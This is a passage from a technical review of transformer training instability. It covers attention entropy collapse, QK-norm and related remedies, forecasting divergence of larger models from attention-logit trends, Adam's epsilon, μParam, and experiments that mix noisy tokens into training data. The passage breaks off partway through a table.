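where $\sigma(W)$ is the spectral norm of $W$ and $\gamma$ is a learned number that starts at 1. The new matrix has spectral norm $\gamma$. It can still grow, but only through a single number, and Adam's step for a single number doesn't get bigger as the matrix gets wider. The freedom to grow seems to matter for quality. A version that fixed the norm at 1 reached 69.8 percent accuracy on the image benchmark ImageNet, against 82.2 percent with the learned $\gamma$, though the two training recipes differed in other ways.

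Zhai and colleagues tested σReparam on a vision transformer with eight combinations of learning rate, batch size and warm-up. The standard model diverged in seven of them, while the model with σReparam trained in all eight, even with the normalisation layers at the start of each block removed.

Their translation models come closer to testing the effect of size, because only the depth changed. The two baselines were post-LN, a standard design that normalises after each block, and DeepNorm, a modification for very deep networks. The table shows how many runs out of three diverged or failed to train.

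| Model | 6 layers | 18 layers | 50 layers | 100 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-LN | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Post-LN with σReparam | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| DeepNorm | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| DeepNorm with σReparam | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each layer count here applies to the encoder and the decoder separately. At 18 layers, the failing post-LN model showed entropy collapse but no vanishing gradients. The 50- and 100-layer post-LN models had both problems, which may explain why σReparam did not stabilize the 100-layer one. With three seeds, a difference of two failures to none at 100 layers could easily be chance, but three to none at 50 layers is harder to attribute to chance. The added stability came with lower translation quality, as measured by BLEU. At 100 layers, the DeepNorm model with σReparam scored 28.0, while the one DeepNorm seed that trained successfully without it scored about 29.

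### Does the collapse cause the instability?

In all these experiments, low attention entropy and instability occur together. The collapse may cause the instability, the instability may cause the collapse, or growing weights may cause both. σReparam and QK-norm can prevent both, but they change much more than the entropy, so their success doesn't show which explanation is right.

Zhai and colleagues therefore tried to induce the collapse directly by suddenly multiplying all the attention logits by 10 in a vision transformer that was training normally. When they did this at epoch 10, during warm-up, the entropy in the first layer fell to near zero and training became unstable. At epoch 50 the same change lowered the entropy less, and the model recovered, though it ended with lower accuracy. At epoch 10, the model could recover when the logits were multiplied by a little more than 6, but not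 by about 7. Dividing the logits by 100, which spreads attention out, hurt performance only temporarily, so a sudden change in the logits isn't enough by itself to cause lasting damage.

One proposed explanation for why some runs failed and others recovered is the curvature of the loss. It rose above $38/\eta$, the limit for Adam from edge-of-stability theory, in the runs that failed, and stayed below that limit in the runs that recovered. The comparison is rough because the limit applies to the curvature after Adam's rescaling, but the curvature was measured before rescaling.

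This is good evidence that a sudden sharpening of attention can destabilise a healthy model. It doesn't prove that low entropy itself is responsible, because multiplying the logits by 10 also makes them 10 times as sensitive to every change in the queries and keys. Zhai and colleagues conclude that it remains unclear whether entropy collapse causes the instability.

Sensitivity alone can be enough to destabilize training, even in a model with no softmax or attention. For example, a model with two parameters, $q$ and $k$, can be trained to make their product equal a target $c$, with loss $\tfrac12(qk-c)^2$. At a solution, the largest curvature is $q^2+k^2$, which is at least $2c$, and plain gradient descent is stable only if the learning rate is below $2/(q^2+k^2)$. When $q=k$, this limit is inversely proportional to the product. It is 0.01 for a product of 100 and 0.0001 for a product of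 10,000. Wortsman and colleagues suspect something similar in real transformers, where the instability would result from the quadratic dependence of the logits on the size of the parameters. A transformer trained with Adam differs greatly from this toy model, but the example shows that the product could cause the instability while low entropy is only a side effect of large logits.

Anson and Aitchison (2025), in *Controlling changes to attention logits*, trained language models of about 1 billion parameters at a very high learning rate of 0.03. Lowering the rate for only the query and key weights stabilised training completely. Because the other weights kept the high rate, this result points to the query and key weights as the source of the instability. A lower rate throughout the model would have helped under almost any theory. The experiment does not show whether these weights cause the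 instability through changes in attention entropy.

### Harmless and harmful collapse

*Taming Transformer Without Using Learning Rate Warmup* (Qi, He et al., 2025) found that some attention maps have almost no entropy even in models that train stably, so low entropy alone does not cause instability.

If each of four tokens attends only to itself, the attention matrix is the identity, which has rank 4. If all four attend only to the first token, every row is $(1,0,0,0)$ and the rank is 1. The entropy is zero in both cases. In the first, every token keeps its own information and the layer acts as an ordinary linear layer, while in the second, all four tokens receive the same vector. Qi and colleagues call the high-rank kind of collapse benign and the low-rank kind malignant, and report that a model usually crashes when the malignant kind appears.

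They trace the malignant kind to the matrix $W_Q^{\top}W_K$ (in their notation), which determines how strongly any two token vectors attract each other. Its singular values measure how much it stretches vectors in different directions. Their index is the share of the total squared stretch that belongs to the $s$ largest of the $d_q$ singular values:

$$\mathrm{SEC}(d_q,s)=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{s}\sigma_i^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{d_q}\sigma_i^2}.$$

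With 64 equal singular values, the top four account for 0.06 of the total. In a malignant collapse, a few directions dominate and this share approaches 1.

The proposed mechanism has two parts. First, the gradient of $W_Q^{\top}W_K$ is built from products of the token vectors, so if those vectors become similar, the updates all push in the same few directions. Second, the gradient of the query weights is proportional to the keys, and the gradient of the key weights is proportional to the queries, so growth in one speeds up growth in the other. In a 12-layer vision transformer trained without warm-up, the largest singular value of $W_Q^{\top}W_K$ rose gradually, then jumped to around 200,000 as the loss diverged. In a successful run of a larger model with a long warm-up, it levelled off at a moderate value.

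Qi and colleagues then limited the learning rate whenever an update was too large relative to the existing weights. This let them train vision transformers and GPT-style models without warm-up. Like QK-norm, this remedy is consistent with the theory but doesn't test it specifically, because smaller updates help against many instabilities.

Their account conflicts with that of Zhai and colleagues, who say the attention matrix stays high-rank during entropy collapse and treat low rank as a separate failure. The accounts may differ because the two groups observed different stages or different models, but nobody seems to have measured both rank and entropy across the same set of failures. The distinction matters for monitoring because an alarm based on entropy alone would go off for healthy heads. It might not give early warning either, since Zhai and colleagues saw entropy dip at the same time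 as the loss began to oscillate. The size of the logits or of the query and key weights is more promising, and it changes smoothly enough to extrapolate from small models.

### Limiting the change in the logits

*QUEST* (2026) normalises only the keys, rather than both queries and keys. Query lengths still stayed stable in a vision transformer, and a smaller model trained at two learning rates at which standard attention crashed. This fits the idea that the product of the two vectors causes the instability, because once the key length is fixed, the logits grow only linearly with the query length.

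Anson and Aitchison control how much the logits change from one step to the next. If the queries $Q$ change by $\Delta Q$ and the keys $K$ by $\Delta K$, the matrix of logits $L$ changes by approximately

$$\Delta L \approx \frac{Q\,(\Delta K)^{\top} + (\Delta Q)\,K^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_h}}.$$

Large queries amplify the effect of any change in the keys on the attention scores, and large keys do the same for changes in the queries. The QuacK method therefore sets the learning rate of the query weights in inverse proportion to the size of the key weights, and vice versa. If the key weights have grown to four times their initial size, the learning rate of the query weights is a quarter of its initial value.

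QuacK was developed partly because QK-norm doesn't suit multi-head latent attention, which some recent models use to save memory. This design never writes out the full keys when the model runs, so QK-norm has no keys to normalise. QuacK gave the lowest loss of the methods usable with this design. At the highest learning rate it stayed stable, while the logit clipping developed for the language model Kimi K2 did not. With ordinary attention, QuacK was as stable as QK-norm and trained about 10 percent faster, but its loss was slightly higher.

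It is still unclear whether the change in the logits matters more than their size, because QuacK also limited the largest logits. The runs used one architecture and one dataset and lasted only 5,000 steps, so they can't show whether the logits would have gradually increased later.

### Growth that QK-norm did not stop

Without learned gains, QK-norm caps the logits at $\sqrt{d_h}$, because normalised vectors with $d_h$ entries have length $\sqrt{d_h}$. In ViT-22B, which has 128 entries per head, the cap is 11.3. A head can still focus under this cap. If one of 512 tokens has a logit of 11.3 and the rest are at zero, the entropy is 0.08. But many versions multiply the normalised vectors by learned gains, so the cap no longer holds.

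Qu, Hudovernik and colleagues (2026) report in *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* that, while they were developing models to predict missing values in tables, the learned factors multiplying the attention logits grew excessively in longer runs and in larger models. The largest released model has only 214 million parameters. In a run without QK-norm, the growth ended in an abrupt rise in the gradient norm and the loss. The team added QK-norm with learned gains, which helped. In a run with this version, though, the gains and a separate learned query scale kept growing in one layer while the loss stayed almost flat, and the gradient norm rose only later.

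The query gain, the key gain and the extra scale multiply one another, so if each triples, the logits grow 27-fold. Anyone who monitored only the loss, or only the weights that produce the queries and keys, would have missed this growth, but measuring the logits after applying all the learned factors would have revealed it. This is evidence of a hidden risk from one run, whose loss had not diverged by the end of the published curve.

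Qu and colleagues removed the learned gains and kept a single learned coefficient per head, restrained by weight decay (a steady pull towards zero). They also suggest why the factors keep growing. Widely spread attention averages many value vectors, which partly cancel. The average of 512 unrelated vectors of equal length is about 1/23 as long as each one. Concentrating attention on one token therefore makes the layer's output much larger, and if that lowers the loss, training sharpens attention further. Normalising the layer's output should break this loop. It stabilised their development runs but lowered accuracy, so they dropped it.

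Even the restrained version was sensitive to the number format. When the models that predict numerical values were trained in BF16, the average coefficient in one layer grew to about 30 times its value under FP16, and the predictions got worse. The team therefore used FP16, despite its narrower range, for the first stage of training those models.

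## Forecasting the failure of a 4.8-billion-parameter model from smaller ones

Attention logits can grow large while the loss still looks normal, so they are a natural quantity to extrapolate from small models to a larger one. In 2023, Wortsman and colleagues at Google DeepMind raised the learning rate to make small models fail in the way large ones had. They then used the trend in the logits to predict that a 4.8-billion-parameter model they had not yet trained would diverge.

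### Small models fail at higher learning rates

The models resembled GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and learned to predict the next token in C4, a public collection of web text. Each run took 100,000 steps with 256 sequences of 512 tokens per step, or 13.1 billion tokens in all. The learning rate rose for 5,000 steps, then fell along a cosine curve. The optimiser was AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay. Larger models were wider and had more layers and attention heads.

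Wortsman and colleagues trained each size at seven peak learning rates: 0.0003, 0.001, 0.003, 0.01, 0.03, 0.1 and 0.3. The highest is about 2,000 times the peak rate of the K2-Horizon flagship. For each size they plotted the final loss against the learning rate, and they summarised each curve with a number called learning-rate sensitivity:

$$S = \mathbb{E}_{\eta\in[a,b]}\bigl[\min(\ell(\mathcal{A}(\eta)),\,\ell_0)-\ell^*\bigr].$$

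Here $\ell(\mathcal{A}(\eta))$ is the validation loss after training at learning rate $\eta$, $\ell^*$ is the lowest loss at any rate in the range, and $\ell_0$ is the loss before training. With seven rates, the expectation is an average of seven numbers. Capping the loss at $\ell_0$ means a run whose loss exploded counts as no worse than an untrained model.

Suppose the best loss is 3.0 and the untrained loss is 10.4. If the seven runs end 0.2, 0.1, 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 above the best, the sensitivity is the average of these, 0.2. If the two highest rates diverge instead, each counts as 7.4 above the best, and the sensitivity rises to 2.2. In practice, then, the sensitivity depends mostly on how many of the seven rates fail. Wortsman and colleagues recommend reading it next to the full loss curves, because a model that learns nothing at any rate also has a sensitivity of zero. If the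 best learning rate shifts, the range of rates tested has to shift with it.

Without QK-norm, larger models diverged at lower learning rates. Two models that differed about a thousandfold in size both diverged at high learning rates as their attention logits grew, and QK-norm prevented this in both. With QK-norm, a model of 1.2 billion parameters trained to a low loss even at a learning rate of 0.3. Sensitivity to the learning rate still rose with model size, but it started much lower than without QK-norm.

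There is fairly good evidence that the small models failed at extreme learning rates for the same reason that large models fail at ordinary ones, because they showed the same internal symptom and responded to the same remedy. QK-norm also made no visible difference to the loss up to the critical learning rate at which models without it began to fail. The same approach worked for a second failure, in which the output logits drift. This failure appeared in a model of just 2.4 million parameters at a learning rate of 0.1, and adding z-loss, a penalty that keeps the logits from drifting, prevented it.

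It is unresolved whether entropy collapse causes the failure. When Wortsman and colleagues replaced the softmax in attention with a squared ReLU, in which raising one weight does not lower the others, the logits still grew and training still failed. This makes the product of queries and keys a more likely cause than the softmax.

*LayerRoPE* (2026) applies the same sensitivity measure to models with 58 million to 1.3 billion parameters. *Measuring the local shape of learning-rate transfer curves* (2026) defines sensitivity differently, as the average of the five smallest slopes along the curve, which measures how flat the flattest part is. It found no consistent rise or fall in this value as width increased from 256 to 4,096. The bottom of a curve can stay equally flat while the failing edge moves to lower learning rates, so this result is compatible with findings from the first measure.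 QK-norm widened the range of good learning rates in that paper too, but it also raised the validation loss.

QK-norm alone does not always prevent divergence. In *Screening Is Enough* (2026), a 45-million-parameter transformer with QK-norm as its only added protection diverged at a learning rate of 1, but trained stably when the researchers added another normalisation step.

### From logits to a forecast

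The forecast used models without QK-norm. For each model size and learning rate, Wortsman and colleagues recorded the largest attention logit at step 2,000 in block 0, the first layer, which typically had the largest logits. The values were uninformative much earlier in training, and much later the unstable runs had already diverged.

They noticed that every run with a logit above 10,000 diverged. For each learning rate, they fitted a quadratic curve to the largest logit as a function of model size. At a learning rate of 0.01, the curve predicted that the largest logit would exceed 10,000 at the next model size, 4.8 billion parameters. They trained that model at 0.01 and it diverged. Its largest logit was close to the predicted value.

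The match between the predicted and measured logits is stronger evidence for the method than the divergence. The learning rate at which training fails was already known to fall with model size, so anyone might have guessed that a bigger model would fail at 0.01. A yes-or-no guess like that is more likely to be right by luck than a prediction of the logit's size. Still, the fitted quadratic has three adjustable coefficients, and it had to extrapolate only to about four times the size of the 1.2-billion-parameter model.

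At step 2,000 of the 5,000-step warm-up, the learning rate had reached only 40 percent of its peak, or 0.004 in the run that confirmed the forecast. The limit of 10,000 therefore probably applies only to this schedule. A slower warm-up would give the logits less time at high learning rates before the measurement, so a run with a smaller reading might still fail later.

Instead of forecasting, a team could start the large run and check its logits at step 2,000. With the same batch size, compute is roughly proportional to parameters times steps, so 2,000 steps at 4.8 billion parameters take about a twelfth of the compute of one full run at 1.2 billion. The forecast saves compute only if most of the small runs stop early too. Its greater benefit is that the team learns about the problem before it commits to an architecture, or before it has the hardware to start the large run.

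### Where a limit of 10,000 comes from

Wortsman and colleagues found the limit from runs that had already failed. They could produce many such runs by raising the learning rate, but this works only for failures that a high learning rate causes. So they also asked whether they could have found the limit without varying the learning rate and model size.

When researchers rescaled the queries and keys of a 10-million-parameter model so that its largest attention logit was about a chosen constant $\kappa$, the loss began to deteriorate at a $\kappa$ of about 1,000. By 10,000, the loss was higher than that of a model with no layers, which predicts each token from the one before it.

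This independently indicates that logits become dangerous somewhere between 1,000 and 10,000, which would have been useful to know in advance. The test is indirect, because the model had to learn with large logits from the start, while in a real failure the logits grow after the model has already learned something. It shows that logits of this size prevent learning, but not that they cause divergence. Wortsman and colleagues call the experiment preliminary in the conference version of the paper.

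The closest thing to a replication, by Zhang and colleagues, partly supports the limit. They found that one limit held across model sizes when a high learning rate caused the instability, in three dense models of up to 2.8 billion parameters and one mixture-of-experts model (in which each token uses only some of the parameters). Their limit was lower, about 4,000, which they attribute to measuring at step 1,000 of a shorter schedule. Like the original limit, theirs was fitted to runs they had already made, and they did not use it to forecast a larger model.

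The number doesn't carry over to models outside such closely matched families. *MUON-RT Reusing the Teacher's Trajectory for Momentum-Free Muon for LLM Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct works well with a largest attention logit of about 4,800, and that fine-tuning changed this maximum by no more than 1 percent. An alarm set at 4,000 would therefore have gone off for a healthy model. The large logits occur in fewer than 30 heads and come from bias terms added to the queries and keys. The models in Wortsman and colleagues' study had no such biases.

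Sequence length also affects logit growth. *Dense Local Dependencies Induce Attention-Logit Explosion and Training Instability* (2025) reports that logits grew more when sequences lengthened from 512 tokens to about 2,000 and 8,000, and less when each head had more dimensions. It also reports that arithmetic precision determined whether large logits led to instability. Wortsman and colleagues used 512 tokens throughout, but large models usually train on much longer sequences, so a curve fitted only against parameter count could underestimate their logits.

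### Gradients that shrink towards Adam's epsilon

The logit forecast concerned an already known failure. For their second forecast, Wortsman and colleagues looked for trends that might cause trouble in models larger than any they had trained. They found one in the gradients of the first fully connected layer in each block. The root mean square of these gradients fell as models grew and as the learning rate rose. At the largest size and highest learning rate, it was about $10^{-8}$, the default value of Adam's $\epsilon$.

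Because Adam adds $\epsilon$ to the $\sqrt{u}$ that it divides by, each update is only a fraction

$$\frac{\sqrt{u}}{\sqrt{u}+\epsilon}$$

of what it would otherwise be. Since $\sqrt{u}$ is roughly the typical size of recent gradients, the fraction depends on how that size compares with $\epsilon$.

| Typical gradient | Share of the intended update |
|---|---|
| 100 times $\epsilon$ | 99% |
| 10 times $\epsilon$ | 91% |
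| equal to $\epsilon$ | 50% |
| a tenth of $\epsilon$ | 9% |
| a hundredth of $\epsilon$ | 1% |

Gradients can therefore shrink a long way with almost no effect on the update, until a further tenfold drop removes most of it. A team that watched only the loss of small models would see no warning until the gradients were close to $\epsilon$, but the gradients fall steadily and can be extrapolated.

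Weight decay makes the problem worse because it keeps shrinking weights after their updates stop. With the decay and schedule used here, a weight that received no updates would shrink to about 0.7 percent of its starting size over a full run. Wortsman and colleagues warn that a whole layer may collapse if its gradients become too small and nobody adjusts $\epsilon$ or the weight decay.

"Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities" reports training a 4.8-billion-parameter model at a learning rate of 0.3 with three values of AdamW's $\epsilon$. At the default $10^{-8}$, the updates became small once the gradients shrank to about the size of $\epsilon$. At $10^{-15}$, the loss was lower and the gradients didn't collapse in the same way. At $10^{-6}$, the loss diverged. A larger $\epsilon$ makes updates smaller, but it may still cause divergence because gradients differ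 in size between layers, so some layers nearly stop updating while others keep changing.

These runs are relevant to the dispute over whether lowering $\epsilon$ prevents loss spikes or makes them larger. Only $\epsilon$ changed between the runs, and lowering it helped. But the failure was slow and happened at an extreme learning rate, so the result doesn't settle what causes spikes.

In the conference version of their paper, Wortsman and colleagues give a mechanism for the shrinking gradients. A higher learning rate produces larger weights, which make each block's output larger. Every block adds its output to the residual stream, so the stream also grows with depth. The last normalisation layer divides the stream by the stream's own size, and the gradient flowing back through that layer is divided by the same number. If the residual stream is ten times as large, the gradient that reaches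 the blocks is about a tenth as large.

This problem can also occur in a real large run without an extreme learning rate. Molybog and colleagues found gradients below $\epsilon$ in Meta's 546-billion-parameter model at a learning rate of only about $2\times10^{-5}$.

The second forecast has also held up better than the first at larger sizes. In *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers*, Everett, Xiao and colleagues (2024), some of whom had worked on the 2023 study, trained tens of thousands of models at fourteen sizes, the largest with 26.8 billion parameters. They calculated how fast gradients shrink with width at the start of training under different parameterizations, which are sets of rules for how starting weights, multipliers and learning rates change with width. In the hidden layers, a model 16 times as wide has gradients a quarter as large under the standard rules,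 but only a sixty-fourth as large under the "mean-field" rules. They therefore predicted that $\epsilon$ would harm mean-field models most, and the experiments confirmed it. Three remedies improved performance significantly, including a version of Adam called Adam-atan2 that removes $\epsilon$.

Later work adds some measurements of what a poor $\epsilon$ costs:

- *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) reports that an $\epsilon$ of $10^{-4}$ raised the loss by 0.10 at a width of 256 and by 0.30 at a width of 1,024. Values from $10^{-10}$ to $10^{-6}$ made little difference at either width.
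- *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), on a family of open language models, reports that lowering $\epsilon$ from $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-8}$ made the gradient norm settle sooner and the loss fall faster. Some popular training code still had $10^{-5}$ as its default.
- *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), about networks that help interpret language models, used $6.25\times10^{-10}$ because the gradients were so small, and went lower still for some of the largest runs as a precaution.

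The value of $\epsilon$ could also be set by a rule. *Don't be lazy* (2025) proposes making $\epsilon$ for hidden layers inversely proportional to width and, in the version it recommends, to depth as well. Doubling both would then divide $\epsilon$ by four.

### Depth, warm-up and weight decay

Wortsman and colleagues used the same learning-rate sweeps to test other choices, this time in models with QK-norm. To separate depth from width, they added layers at a fixed width of 512 and added width at a fixed six layers. Sensitivity to the learning rate grew faster with depth than with width, but at the largest size the deeper models had a lower loss than the wider ones. Increasing both together gave the lowest loss and the most reliable extrapolation of the loss from models with fewer than 100 million parameters.

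Longer warm-up reduced sensitivity to the learning rate, most clearly in the larger models, which were unstable at a learning rate of 0.3 without it. A warm-up that looks unnecessarily long in tests on small models may therefore be needed for larger ones.

Weight decay can make a model look more sensitive to the learning rate than it is if the strength of the decay depends on the learning rate. In the default AdamW of common software libraries, each step shrinks a weight by a fraction equal to the learning rate times a coefficient $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, that is 0.003 percent per step at a peak learning rate of 0.0003 but 3 percent at 0.3, so a sweep over learning rates also changes the weight decay. When Wortsman and colleagues instead kept the peak decay at 0.01 percent per step for every learning rate, sensitivity fell.

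Doubling or halving the number of steps did not meaningfully change sensitivity, and neither did making batches two or four times as large, so researchers can measure it in short runs. But the longest of these runs had only 200,000 steps, so failures that begin much later are still possible.

### Why μParam did not replace QK-norm

μParam, also called μP, addresses a different problem from QK-norm. Its purpose is to let engineers find the best learning rate on a small model and keep it for a large one. In its simplest form, it multiplies the learning rate of each linear layer by a base width divided by the layer's width. With a base of 256, a layer 4,096 wide learns at a sixteenth of the nominal rate.

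In Wortsman and colleagues' experiments, the simple version of μParam kept the best learning rate the same as models grew. But it neither improved the loss nor reduced sensitivity to the learning rate, and QK-norm was still necessary at high learning rates. A fuller version of μParam, combined with QK-norm, trained without diverging at a learning rate of 1, but its best loss at the largest size was no better than the simple version's. Wortsman and colleagues add that sensitivity matters less in practice if the best learning rate doesn't change. An engineer who already knows the right rate has less need for a wide range of safe ones.

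*On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling* (2025) provides a likely reason why μParam isn't enough. Without QK-norm, the highest stable learning rate fell faster than $1/n$, where $n$ is the width, even with longer warm-up. With QK-norm, it fell roughly as $1/n$. μParam lowers the hidden layers' rates exactly as $1/n$. If the stability limit falls as $n^{-1.25}$, for example, a 16-fold increase in width lowers the limit 32-fold, but μParam lowers the rate only 16-fold. The ratio of the limit to the rate then halves, and a small model would show no sign of this.

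Zhang and colleagues provide independent support, as some of their models, trained with μParam but without QK-norm, still diverged on clean data at peak learning rates between about 0.03 and 0.05. Anson and Aitchison's QuacK method, inspired by μParam, does match QK-norm's stability. Unlike QuacK, μParam sets the learning rates once, based on the width, and cannot adjust them as the weights grow.

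Other researchers do find that μParam makes training more stable, but they trace the benefit to a single part of it. In *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026), standard models trained smoothly once the embedding layer's learning rate no longer fell with width. Making that rate fall with width in μParam models destabilised them entirely. Everett and colleagues had already outperformed μParam with a similar recipe, which kept the embedding layer's rate constant, lowered the others in proportion to $1/n$ and left the rest of the model standard. μParam also changes the attention scaling from $1/\sqrt{d_h}$ to $1/d_h$, but this didn't improve stability in the 2026 paper, which agrees with Wortsman and colleagues.

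QK-norm may have removed part of the case for μParam. The original argument was that some internal quantities blow up as a standard model gets wider. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) looked for this growth in standard models with QK-norm and did not find it. In a 4-billion-parameter model, giving each type of module its own best learning rate changed the loss by no more than 0.01 in the later stages of training. A disadvantage of μParam is that the hidden layers' gradients approach $\epsilon$ sooner as the model gets wider. Everett and colleagues calculate that a 16-fold increase in width shrinks these gradients 16-fold at the start of training under full μParam, compared with fourfold under the standard rules.

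### One confirmed forecast

The logit forecast has been tested in only one run of one larger model, at one learning rate. No work from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated the test by predicting that a larger model would fail and then training it to check. Zhang and colleagues reproduced the limit, and Everett and colleagues extended the work on $\epsilon$, but neither group tested the extrapolation of attention logits.

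That test also used an unusually high learning rate of 0.01, about 70 times the peak rate of the K2-Horizon flagship and ten times that of ViT-22B. At the rates teams normally use, the curve should cross the limit only at much larger sizes, so the forecast would have to extrapolate much further than one step up in model size. Wortsman and colleagues didn't test how the forecast's accuracy declines as it extrapolates further.

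The study was also limited to slow divergence and excluded the fast spikes seen in PaLM and Meta's 546-billion-parameter model. A smooth trend in a logit at step 2,000 is unlikely to help much in predicting such spikes, because they depend on a particular batch arriving when the optimiser is in a particular state.

The most serious limitation is that the researchers knew what to measure, because the team that trained ViT-22B had already reported both the failure and the attention logits that accompany it. Before that report, a team could have recorded dozens of internal quantities in its small models, and many would have grown with model size without doing any harm. The forecast shows that a known failure can be predictable, but not that researchers could predict an unknown one. The discovery of the $\epsilon$ problem comes closer to predicting an unknown failure, because no failed run pointed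 to it, although the researchers could still tell from Adam's formula which value would be dangerous.

A 2026 case suggests that the details of a remedy can also matter more in large models than in small ones. Wortsman and colleagues found that QK-norm performed slightly better when applied to each head separately than when applied across the whole layer. *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) describes the same choice in a model with a 7-billion-parameter configuration. With normalisation across the whole layer, a few heads came to dominate, their logits kept growing, and the gradient norm eventually spiked. Normalising each head separately stopped the growth. The report attributes the problem to combining layer-wide normalisation with Muon, a newer optimiser that updates all the heads in a weight matrix together, so size may not be the only reason the choice mattered more.

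Researchers have adopted the idea of imitating a larger model with a harsher setting more widely than the forecast. *How to Scale Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) raises Adam's $\epsilon$ instead of the learning rate. Since gradients shrink as models grow, a small model with a large $\epsilon$ should behave like a larger model with the usual $\epsilon$. In this test, models with a single $\epsilon$ for all layers learned less than models whose $\epsilon$ varied by layer.

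*On the Design of Hyper-Connections* (2026) compares designs that replace the single residual stream with several parallel ones. It stress-tests mixture-of-experts models with 230 billion parameters, about 6 billion of them active for each token, at ten times the reference learning rate. One design had gradient spikes of up to 1.9 million, while gradients in two others stayed bounded. The original 2023 experiments support such a test for failures that a higher learning rate is known to cause. For a new architecture, only a larger run can show whether the high learning rate triggers the same failure that greater size would.

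## Noisy training data: a risk of divergence that rises with model size

Noisy training data, like a high learning rate, can make a small model fail. Zhang and colleagues, at the University of Oxford and Meta, kept the learning rate fixed and mixed random tokens into the training text. Engineers often suspect bad data when a large run diverges, but they can't tell from one failed run whether the data caused it. Small models take little enough compute to train many times with and without the noise.

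### Random tokens in clean text

Web text contains strings that no model can predict, such as the hash codes in software change logs. Collecting enough of them for an experiment would take too much computation, so Zhang and colleagues made artificial noise. They started with part of the training data for Meta's Llama 4 models and, in most experiments, inserted noise tokens at random positions in each document. They drew each one at random from a fixed set, the noise vocabulary. To give a document of $n$ tokens a noise ratio of $\alpha$, they inserted

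$$\frac{n\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

noise tokens. A document of 1,000 tokens therefore gains 53 at a ratio of 5 percent and 1,222 at 55 percent.

The models had between 480 million and 5.2 billion parameters and followed the design of Llama 3, without QK-norm. Because the seed alone can determine whether a run on noisy data diverges, Zhang and colleagues ran each setting with 20 seeds and reported the share of runs that diverged. They counted runs that spiked but recovered as stable.

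None of the 220 clean-data baseline runs across the eleven dense models diverged, so the noise must have caused nearly all the divergences. The individual rates are less precise, since a rate of 50 percent measured over 20 runs has a standard error of 11 percentage points.

The runs also covered only the beginning of training. In the experiments on noise type and model size, the learning rate schedule was designed for 15 trillion tokens, but the runs used only about 5.2 billion, or 0.035 percent. The measured divergence rates are therefore minimum estimates for a full run.

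### Fewer kinds of noise token, more failures

Zhang and colleagues first varied the noise vocabulary from five tokens to the full 200,000, using a ten-layer model with 540 million parameters and 55 percent noise. Training diverged more often with smaller noise vocabularies. Each noise token makes up 11 percent of the text when there are five of them, but appears only about once in 360,000 tokens when there are 200,000. A smaller noise vocabulary therefore makes the text more repetitive, which may be what destabilises training, but the experiments don't test that explanation.

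The choice of the five tokens made little difference to how often training diverged. Some sets contained tokens that each appeared about 12 million times in the clean text, while others contained tokens that never appeared there. The correlation between how frequent a set's tokens were in the clean text and its divergence rate was only 0.125.

Inserting noise between clean tokens caused more divergences than overwriting clean tokens with noise. Overwriting destroys some of the clean text and inserting doesn't, so the loss of clean text can't be the main cause of the divergences. For their later experiments, Zhang and colleagues used the most harmful combination they had found, which was to insert noise drawn from a vocabulary of five tokens.

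### Depth raises the risk more than width

More noise led to more divergences at every model size, and larger models diverged more often at the same noise ratio. Zhang and colleagues then varied width and depth separately.

| What grew | Layers | Width | Parameters | Divergence rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 5 to 20 | 1,024 to 4,096 | 480 million to 5.2 billion | rose |
| Width only | 10 | 1,024 to 4,096 | 540 million to 3.4 billion | changed little |
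| Depth only | 5 to 35 | 2,048 | 1.1 to 2.5 billion | rose sharply |

In the separate comparisons, the deepest model, with 35 layers and 2.5 billion parameters, was the most prone to diverge. It diverged in 15 percent of runs with only 5 percent noise. The widest model was less prone to diverge even though it had more parameters (3.4 billion), so parameter count alone would have predicted the risk poorly.

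Fifteen percent of 20 runs is only three, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 38 percent. If the noise had no effect, three failures among 20 noisy and 20 clean runs would still all fall in the noisy group about 12 percent of the time. The trend across depths and noise ratios is stronger evidence than this one result.

The comparison between width and depth is also flawed because Zhang and colleagues used μParam, which lowers the learning rate of the hidden layers as they get wider but, in its standard form, doesn't adjust it for depth. With their base width of 256 and nominal peak rate of 0.0185, the hidden layers would learn at about 0.0046 in a model 1,024 wide and 0.0012 in one 4,096 wide. The 35-layer model, however, trained at the same rate as the five-layer one. Some of the deeper models' extra failures may therefore come from a learning rate that was too high for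 them. This is probably not the whole explanation, because Wortsman and colleagues also found depth riskier than width in models without μParam.

The chemistry models in *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* suggest that depth is risky even without noisy text. They were trained on molecules that software had assembled from known building blocks by fixed rules. Their loss sometimes jumped permanently, which never happened below ten layers and seemed more likely as depth increased. The jumps occurred with several different shuffles of the data, and the team couldn't trace them to particular training examples. Switching from 16-bit to 32-bit arithmetic made no difference. The team stopped the jumps by placing the normalisation layers before each block and making the optimiser's second moment respond faster to new gradients. One statistic of the feedforward weights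 changed abruptly just after the jump, too late to serve as a warning.

Mixture-of-experts models can add parameters without adding layers or width. In the versions that Zhang and colleagues tested, each layer had 16 feedforward networks, called experts, and a router sent each token to two of them. These models diverged about as often as dense models with the same number of active parameters at all three sizes tested, despite a concern that some experts would receive most of the noise and destabilise the rest of the model. One of the mixture-of-experts models had 3.7 billion parameters, of which 1.3 billion were active, so the additional parameters did not seem to add much risk.

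In a run that diverged at 35 percent noise, the share of noise an expert received was almost uncorrelated with the size of its output (−0.009). Still, with 20 seeds per model, a comparison at a single size could easily miss a 20-percentage-point difference in divergence rate.

### Two causes, two thresholds

Zhang and colleagues also asked whether attention logits could distinguish failures caused by noise from those caused by a high learning rate. They trained the 540-million-parameter model under each condition, choosing settings that gave both groups of runs similar divergence rates. They compared the largest attention logit at step 1,000, halfway through warm-up.

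| | High learning rate | Noisy data |
|---|---|---|
| Noise ratio | 0 | 30 to 70 percent |
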